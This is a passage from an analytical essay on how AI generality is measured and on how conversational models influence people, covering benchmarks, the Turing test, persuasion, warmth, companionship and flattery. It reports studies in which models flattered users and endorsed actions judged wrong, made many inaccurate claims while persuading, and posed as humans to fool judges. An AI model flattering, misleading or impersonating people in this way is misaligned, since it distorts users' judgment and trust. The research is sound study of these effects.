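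Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans offers this as an explanation of why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores rise. But the average span underfoot falls to 3.4 metres, well within the walker's limit. A model can therefore become good enough to use without checking while staying just as uneven in relative terms.

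A user who could see the pylons would use the short spans and avoid the long ones. In practice, users have to learn where a model is reliable, and Gans shows that this is slow when there are many different kinds of task. His conclusion about exposure depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. But developers have good reason to train their models most heavily on the most common requests, which would put more pylons around those tasks. Gans's model clearly explains how averages could mislead users, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

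### Whether simple failures persist

Schneider gave counting as an example of a savant system's weakness, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel added that AI could not reliably interpret everyday scenes. A test from November 2026 shows how far these weaknesses persist. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected social media posts that mocked leading models for elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same types. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

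The final test has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from the first half of 2026 had failed it at least once, and they kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved the original. They then tested 18 models, nearly all of which came out after they had finished writing the questions.

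The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People with only pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. So on questions chosen because earlier models had failed them, the best models of late 2026 were more accurate than the average person. A single wrong answer to a simple question is now weak evidence that a leading model is worse than people at such questions.

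The models did less well when they had to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8%. One of the weaker models could solve nearly every group at least once but got all 16 answers right only 18.6% of the time.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The actual figure is 85.8%, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions, which makes them more like Gans's long spans than occasional slips.

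Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were to questions about visual perception. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with those about text and symbols. Schneider's point about counting therefore still holds mainly for objects in pictures. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people repeatedly on the same questions, so they can't say whether people would be more consistent than the best models.

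### One factor behind many tests

Models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, so a model that does well at mathematics is more likely than others to do well at programming. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, which he explained with a general factor he called g.

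Researchers look for such a factor by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In the simplest case, there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation, r. The best combination then accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five unrelated tests, the share is 20%. If every pair correlates at 0.875, it is 90%.

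*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that share for 19 models on five benchmarks. Larger samples give lower but still high figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70%, with signs of two further factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6%.

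Epoch AI, a research group, uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method gives each model one number for ability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, then adjusts these numbers to fit the published scores. The method assumes that one dimension of ability is enough, so a rising index isn't additional evidence for that assumption.

The general factor is real, but its cause is uncertain. Newer models usually have more computing power, better data and better post-training, which would raise their scores on everything even if the abilities had nothing else in common. In Ilić and Gignac's study, model size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor. The choice of tests also matters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its own result partly as a warning that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.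 Dhar and colleagues compared scores on ARC-AGI with those on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that the two often ranked models differently.

A strong correlation also leaves room for large differences. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested how many distinct ideas 30 versions of mostly 2025 models could produce. The number of ideas on general questions correlated at 0.76 with the number on scientific ones, yet the models' rankings differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced many ideas about condensed matter physics and fewer about nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience and worse in fundamental physics. Counting ideas is a rough measure of creativity, but each model was clearly uneven across fields.

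### How both findings can be true

A general factor describes how models compare with one another, while an uneven profile describes how one model's abilities compare with each other. The following scores are invented.

| Invented scores (%) | Proofs | Programming | Law questions | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 35 | 45 | 5 |
| Middle model | 55 | 60 | 65 | 15 |
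| New model | 90 | 85 | 80 | 35 |
| An adult with no special training | 5 | 10 | 40 | 98 |

Across the three models, every pair of tests correlates above 0.96, so one factor accounts for nearly all the variation. Yet each model is far worse at counting than at anything else. The correlations don't reflect this, because they depend only on whether models that score above average on one test also score above average on another. If all three models had scored 30 points higher at counting, the correlations would be the same.

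Adding the adult to the sample lowers the correlation between proofs and counting from nearly 1 to about −0.5. A general factor describes the population it was measured in, so one found among language models may not hold for a population that includes people.

This makes Chilson and Schwitzgebel's fourth claim too strong for some comparisons and right for others. The new model beats the middle one on every test in the table, and the middle one beats the old one, so any set of weights ranks the three models in the same order. Weights can change the ranking when each system beats the other on at least one test. With equal weights, the new model beats the adult by 72.5 to about 38. If counting makes up 60% of the total and the other tests share the rest equally, the adult wins by about 66 to 55. So the claim that a model is more capable than last year's can hold regardless of the weights, even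 when the claim that it has reached the human level depends on them.

### Generality as the reverse of spread

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) try to measure a system's generality without comparing it with a population. They separate generality from capability. A fully general system, in their sense, solves every task up to some level of difficulty. That level can be low, so a simple assistant that completes every easy task and no hard ones would be very general but not very capable.

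Their calculation starts from ψ(h), the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves:

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

difficulty-weighted success: M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1 / S

The integrals add up over all difficulties. Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the system solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows as the system fails at more easy tasks and succeeds at more hard ones.

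Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 4, and two invented systems both solve 62.5% of tasks overall.

| Difficulty | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady system | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Scattered system | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Both have a capability of 2.5. For the steady system, M is 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.25, or 3.25, so its spread is √(6.5 − 6.25) = 0.5 and its generality is 2. For the scattered system, M is 5, so its spread is √(10 − 6.25), or about 1.94, and its generality is about 0.52. The steady system is nearly four times as general, although an ordinary average would be the same for both. The steady system is also easier to rely on, because anyone who knows a task's difficulty can predict fairly well whether the system will succeed.

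The metric sometimes gives surprising results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had 48 people and 12 programs continue or complete sequences of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns scored very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard sequences and missed easy ones with a different kind of pattern. In a separate comparison on simple reward-seeking tasks, learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

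The result depends on what counts as difficult. If a task is hard when most people fail it, then counting mugs is easy and research mathematics is hard, so a language model that does the mathematics but sometimes miscounts mugs will look scattered. The same model may look steady if a task is instead hard when most models fail it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ranked 419 programs that identify species of iris from flower measurements. The most general program was a type of decision tree under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine, which works quite differently, under another. The metric removes the need to weight subjects but requires a ranking of tasks by difficulty, which is just as open to dispute.

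Dhar and colleagues recommend the same metric for language models, but their formula for spread measures how far successes lie from their average difficulty. With this formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets a generality of about 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets about 0.43, even though it can do everything the first can and more. The original formula gives both systems the maximum generality.

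### The Levels of AGI grid

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, which keeps the words "narrow" and "general" but combines each with a level of performance. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classified systems of the time by both breadth and performance.

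| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

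Rating performance separately from generality corrects the biggest fault of a single scale, since Deep Blue no longer has to rank below an ordinary person to count as narrow. Morris and colleagues could also give the best language models two ratings, "competent" at a few narrow tasks such as writing short essays and "emerging" in general. They rate autonomy separately, on its own set of levels.

But the grid measures only performance by degree, and its two columns for breadth are just "narrow" and "general". A general system reaches a level when it meets the standard on most cognitive tasks, but the framework doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". Suppose a system is better than 99% of skilled adults at six tasks out of ten and no better than an unskilled person at the other four. It is a "virtuoso" if "most" means more than half, but only "emerging" if it means eight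 out of ten. Uneven systems, including today's language models, are the most likely to move several levels when the definition of "most" changes.

### Ten domains and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies in more detail which tasks to include. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of mental test results. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of specific skills at the bottom. The paper leaves out touch, smell and movement, and defines ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. A score of 100% means a system matches a well-educated adult in all ten.

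| Domain (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
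| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is informative because it shows a zero for storing memories, which no average of popular benchmarks would have shown. Aguilera Briones also credits the framework with taking its structure from an existing theory, so a developer can't quietly drop a weak domain after seeing the results. He distinguishes this structure from the tests and weights for AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose themselves.

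The total is quite sensitive to those weights. If only knowledge, writing, mathematics and reasoning count, GPT-5 scores 90%. If the three memory domains make up half the total and the other seven share the rest, it scores about 48%. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should get nine points for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using an ordinary average, because strengths can make up for a missing ability. With a geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, GPT-5's total would be zero.

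Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is an argument against their own method of adding up points.

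There seem to be no scores for current models. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, relied on the scores in the original table. GPT-5's 57% is therefore a poor guide to models such as Astra, which does far better at mathematics and unfamiliar games than anything available in 2025.

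Anyone rating a new model would also have to decide whether its saved notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't want them to hide a missing ability. A customer who needs an assistant to remember last week's meeting may not care whether the memory is in the model's parameters or in a file. The memory domain is worth ten points, so the decision could change a model's total by as much as several years of progress in a weaker domain would.

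### What a convention can do

Other indexes depend just as much on someone's choice of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index built from nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and lists fourteen others that the company has retired. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose eleven fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, because they expect AI to earn the most money there, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on their test in the same month that the best models scored above 96% on Humanity's First Exam. Both scores can be accurate, but neither measures AI's overall ability.

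A defender of these scales can reply that useful measures often rest on conventions. Statisticians calculate inflation by choosing a basket of goods and weighting each one by how much households spend on it. A pensioner who spends heavily on heating faces a different rate from a student who spends heavily on rent, and no single basket is right for both. The index is still useful because statisticians publish the weights, justify them by what people buy, and change them according to known rules.

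This reply works against anyone who thinks an arbitrary element makes a scale worthless, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't have to think that. They hold that generality is always relative to the goals and environments someone is interested in, and a price index is relative to a purpose in the same way. A hospital could weight tasks by how often its doctors face them and get a score that is useful for deciding what to buy. That score still wouldn't provide a threshold, independent of any purpose, at which a system becomes general. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale is good evidence that GPT-5 was broader than GPT-4, since GPT-5 did at least as well in all ten domains, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI.

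None of these scales measures how a system affects its users. Hendrycks and colleagues test theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, but not whether a system changes anyone's beliefs. GPT-5's score of 57% on their test doesn't depend on how many people use it, and they state that the score doesn't directly predict how AI will spread through the economy.

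## Fluent conversation and its influence on individuals

Fluency is the ability to converse in natural language that suits the context. It differs from competence, because an answer can be right or wrong however well it is phrased. It also differs from having a mind. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person produces fluent Chinese without understanding any of it.

People who talk fluently about a subject usually know and understand it. Someone who can discuss a rare disease at length, for example, has probably studied medicine and certainly has a mind. People therefore naturally treat fluency as a sign of knowledge and understanding, and they do the same with software, where the sign is much less reliable.

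### ELIZA and social responses to computers

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and applied a rule that turned the sentence into a question. "I am worried about my exams" might produce "How long have you been worried about your exams?" The program contained no information about exams or worry, but a therapist can keep asking questions without showing any knowledge of the world. ELIZA was narrow in every sense. It had one task and a closed scope, a person had to write each new rule, and an unusual sentence could easily expose its limits.

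To Weizenbaum's surprise, people often spent hours telling ELIZA their secrets, as Petrova (2026) recounts in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Researchers now call the tendency to see human qualities in a simple program "the ELIZA effect."

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford University studied such reactions experimentally. They concluded that people apply social rules to computers, often without noticing. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it more favourably when it asked for the rating than when a different computer did, as if they were being polite to it.

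People with different needs can also respond very differently to the same program. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites an experiment in which participants who were told they were the type to end up alone then attributed more of a mind to machines.

### The Turing test and the persona

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues cite this result as evidence of general intelligence. Jones and Bergen used the three-party test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, an online research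 platform, and analysed 1,023 games.

All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Some also had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| How often judges picked the machine as the human (%) | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
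| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model any more knowledgeable. GPT-4o could program, translate and explain chemistry, yet it did no better than ELIZA. It might have done much better with the persona, but Jones and Bergen didn't test that in this experiment. They chose the persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the 73% success rate came from a search for a good impersonator.

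Two other tests gave ELIZA similar scores. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), an earlier online test, found that ELIZA passed as human in 22% of games, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) again found 22% for ELIZA, with 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for real people. In both tests, each judge talked to only one partner.

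The judges' behaviour helps explain the results. In the 2025 test, they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To justify their verdicts, they mostly cited the partner's writing style or the flow of the conversation. One judge identified ELIZA as the human because the real person seemed too hostile to be human. Judges were among the most accurate when they identified a partner as human for not knowing something that any AI should know, so a model has to appear less competent than it is to pass.

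Turing wanted the judge to be able to ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". A long interrogation by specialists would test that breadth, but five minutes of small talk mainly tests fluency. This only slightly weakens Chen and colleagues' argument, because they also rely on expert performance. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. A machine with that ability could help a fraudster, for example, whether or not it is general.

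### What makes a model persuasive

If influence followed from generality, more general models should change more minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive 19 language models were in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The positions covered 707 issues and were balanced between left and right. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

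The researchers measured persuasion by how much higher these participants' final ratings were than those of a control group that had no such conversation. The average difference across conditions was 9.4 points.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

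Hackenburg and colleagues also compared factors that might make one model more persuasive than another. One was scale, which they measured by the computing power used to train a model. Larger models are usually broader, so scale is the closest proxy for breadth in this study.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the scale, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the scale, models with identical post-training | 1.83 |
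| Ten times the scale, models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 (not reliably above zero) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Picking the best of several replies, openly available models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, and the researchers attribute the gap in persuasiveness between them to post-training. The gap was larger than the 3.19 points they would expect from making a model a hundred times bigger. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its post-training, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive, or whether OpenAI intended that effect.

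The researchers also did their own post-training for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the conversational model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations produced no significant gain.

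Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. In their study, however, the small model wrote the replies, and a reward model selected which ones people saw. That reward model was a version of GPT-4o, a much larger and broader model. The result shows how much tuning can do, but it is weaker evidence that a small model could be as persuasive on its own.

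The most persuasive conversations contained the most information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Instructing models to use facts made them more persuasive than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

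Many of those claims were false. Across all the experiments, another model rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the newer GPT-4o, the rate was 78% in general but 62% when it was instructed to use facts. The reward model's small gain in persuasion came with a small loss of accuracy. The combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points, and almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

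The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A model asked for many facts may run out of true ones. Either way, the participants responded to fluent, detailed argument even when the details were wrong.

The participants were paid, and the models were instructed to persuade them. Few people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing public-sector pay with a chatbot, so the effects in ordinary life may be much smaller. The experiments also ended in May 2025, and today's leading models are several generations newer.

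### Influence without conversation

Feed-ranking algorithms can change people's attitudes without conversing with them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X, conducted in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it either moved down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, or inserted more of them. Control groups saw their usual feeds.

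Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each effect is equivalent to at least three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

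Both estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The feeds also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in time spent on X or in how often people liked and shared posts. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that showing posts in chronological order had no effect on polarisation. The effect therefore seems to depend on which posts an algorithm promotes.

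A language model scored the posts, so the system wasn't purely narrow. But its one fixed job was to identify political posts and check each for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content. Participants never talked to it and saw only the resulting order of their posts. The measured influence didn't require fluency, and the model's breadth was useful only for sorting.

### Warmth and attachment

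*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes close to an ideal test of whether a model's manner matters when its breadth stays the same. In a single Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the researchers identified a pattern of internal activity linked to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and interest in the user's life. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to create five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm. A check with 297 people found little loss of coherence.

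In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones had these effects, on scales of 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
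| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Helpfulness of the model | +0.2 (not significant) |

Participants' beliefs about the model's consciousness changed even though they all talked to the same underlying model, so these beliefs are poor evidence about whether it has a mind. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the model even though this took extra time.

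The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics with the model. Personal conversations raised reliance on the model by 8.6 points, about three times as much as warmth did.

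None of this noticeably improved people's emotional or social health. Warmth changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations and social health by 0.04, and neither effect was significant. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

### Companionship and loneliness

Other randomised trials have mostly found no lasting effect on loneliness in either direction. Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. Users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, but the researchers didn't assign people to see it that way, and users were judging the effects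 on themselves.

In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, researchers assigned 296 first-year students to text with a chatbot, text with another student, or write one sentence a day in a journal. They designed the chatbot, "Sam," to be an ideal supportive friend. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' moods, but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

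The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people also need to give support, and students did express more empathy to human partners than to Sam. The result may also have simpler explanations. Petrova notes that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the result may not apply to isolated older people.

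*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people that varied whether the chatbot used text or voice and what people discussed with it. The assigned conditions had no significant effects. In every condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

The researchers didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot, so the result doesn't establish that heavy use does harm. Lonely people may talk to it more. The same problem affects a year-long survey of more than 2,000 people, reported by 404 Media, that linked higher chatbot use with greater loneliness.

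### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them when they don't deserve it. The evidence that it affects people's judgment is stronger than the evidence about loneliness. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy was in 11 models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

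Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked with a flattering or a non-flattering model about a real conflict of their own. All ratings used seven-point scales.

| Effect of flattery (points) | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
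|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

These judgments depended on whether the reply took the participant's side. A warm, humanlike style made no significant difference, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth affects attachment, because a chatbot's tone and its willingness to agree seem to influence different things.

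In the experiments with imagined conflicts, part of the difference may come from the comparison reply, which told people they were in the wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by comparing a flattering chatbot with one that offered several perspectives and took no side. In their longest study, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or had no chatbot.

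People normally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 against 5.70. Both differences were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Flattery had no significant effect on the time people spent with others, on how well they felt other people understood them, or on their intellectual humility.

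The two teams also have different evidence about how flattery works. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that flattering replies mentioned the other person in a conflict less often, and they suggested that this makes users focus on themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a similar idea in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found that a single flattering conversation didn't make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Flattery may therefore work mainly by making people more confident that they acted well.

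When Ibrahim and colleagues gave participants a choice between three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Training models on such short-term preferences will tend to make them more flattering, even if developers don't intend it.

### Whether breadth predicts influence

These experiments support an argument against using "narrow" and "general" to predict a system's effects on people:

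1. A category that people use to predict something should be a good guide to it.
2. People use "narrow" and "general" to predict how much a system will influence individuals.
3. Systems of the same breadth can have very different influence, depending on how developers tune and design them and how people use them.
4. Some systems with very little breadth influence people as well.
5. So breadth alone is a poor guide to a system's influence.

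The second premise is true of only some people. Bostrom, for example, expected the profound issues to come only from general machines. But a researcher who uses "general" only to describe what a system can do makes no such prediction, so the argument doesn't apply to that use of the word.

The third premise has the best evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of a model. Kirk and colleagues changed only the warmth of one model, and the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasion although they were about the same size. For the fourth premise, the feed experiment measured effects, but the evidence from ELIZA consists only of anecdotes about people confiding in it, and nobody has shown that it could change someone's mind about taxation.

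Scale does raise persuasion, as defenders of breadth can point out. The largest model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was trained with about 64,000 times as much computation as the smallest. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, the predicted difference in persuasion is about 7.6 points, more than twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Tuning mattered more than scale only when the models being compared were already fairly similar in size. Breadth probably also contributes through knowledge, since a model needs broad knowledge to produce 25 relevant claims about any of 707 issues.

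The experiments were also limited because nearly all the systems in them were language models, which are already broad compared with a chess engine. A chess engine couldn't have taken part. Most of the effects of conversation may require some breadth, even if further breadth doesn't predict their size well.

Breadth also brings a system into more parts of a person's life. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used apps designed for companionship. In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar expects agents built on language models to serve as companions, change how people's attention is directed, and let people control all their other software through language.

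This objection shows that breadth matters, but breadth alone is still a poor guide to an assistant's influence. If we know that an assistant is broad, we know that it could affect someone's politics, friendships and work, but not whether it will flatter them, argue with them or give them accurate facts. Breadth does make these design choices matter more, because a developer who makes a general assistant more flattering can change the advice people get about a marriage, a job and an illness at the same time.

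## Effects on shared language, culture and institutions

The experiments on persuasion, warmth and flattery measured changes in people who had talked to a model. Other effects appear only when many people use models, and they also reach people who don't. Cover letters are an example. The first applicant to use a chatbot gets a better letter and an advantage over the others. Once nearly every applicant uses one, the letters no longer help an employer tell strong candidates from weak ones. The employer may then add a test or rely more on personal contacts, which changes the chances of being hired even for applicants who have never used AI.

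Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, argued that developers miss effects of this kind because they concentrate on individual users, for instance by checking for false or toxic answers. They want researchers to study groups too, as well as institutions, which they define as durable systems of social rules such as law, religion and the family. When ChatGPT reached colleges, for example, it mattered which students were best equipped to use it for homework and which were more likely to get caught, and testing the accuracy of its answers would not show either.

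### A technology like print or like a market

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an influential paper published in *Science* in March 2025, argues that people should stop thinking of large models primarily as intelligent agents. It compares the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Its authors are the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans.

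Cultural technologies, such as libraries and internet search, let people use information that others have gathered. Social technologies coordinate large numbers of people by condensing what they know into something simple enough to act on. For example, a baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less of it without knowing about the drought abroad that caused the rise. Prices are useful because they leave out almost everything, but they may also leave out something important, such as the pollution a product causes.

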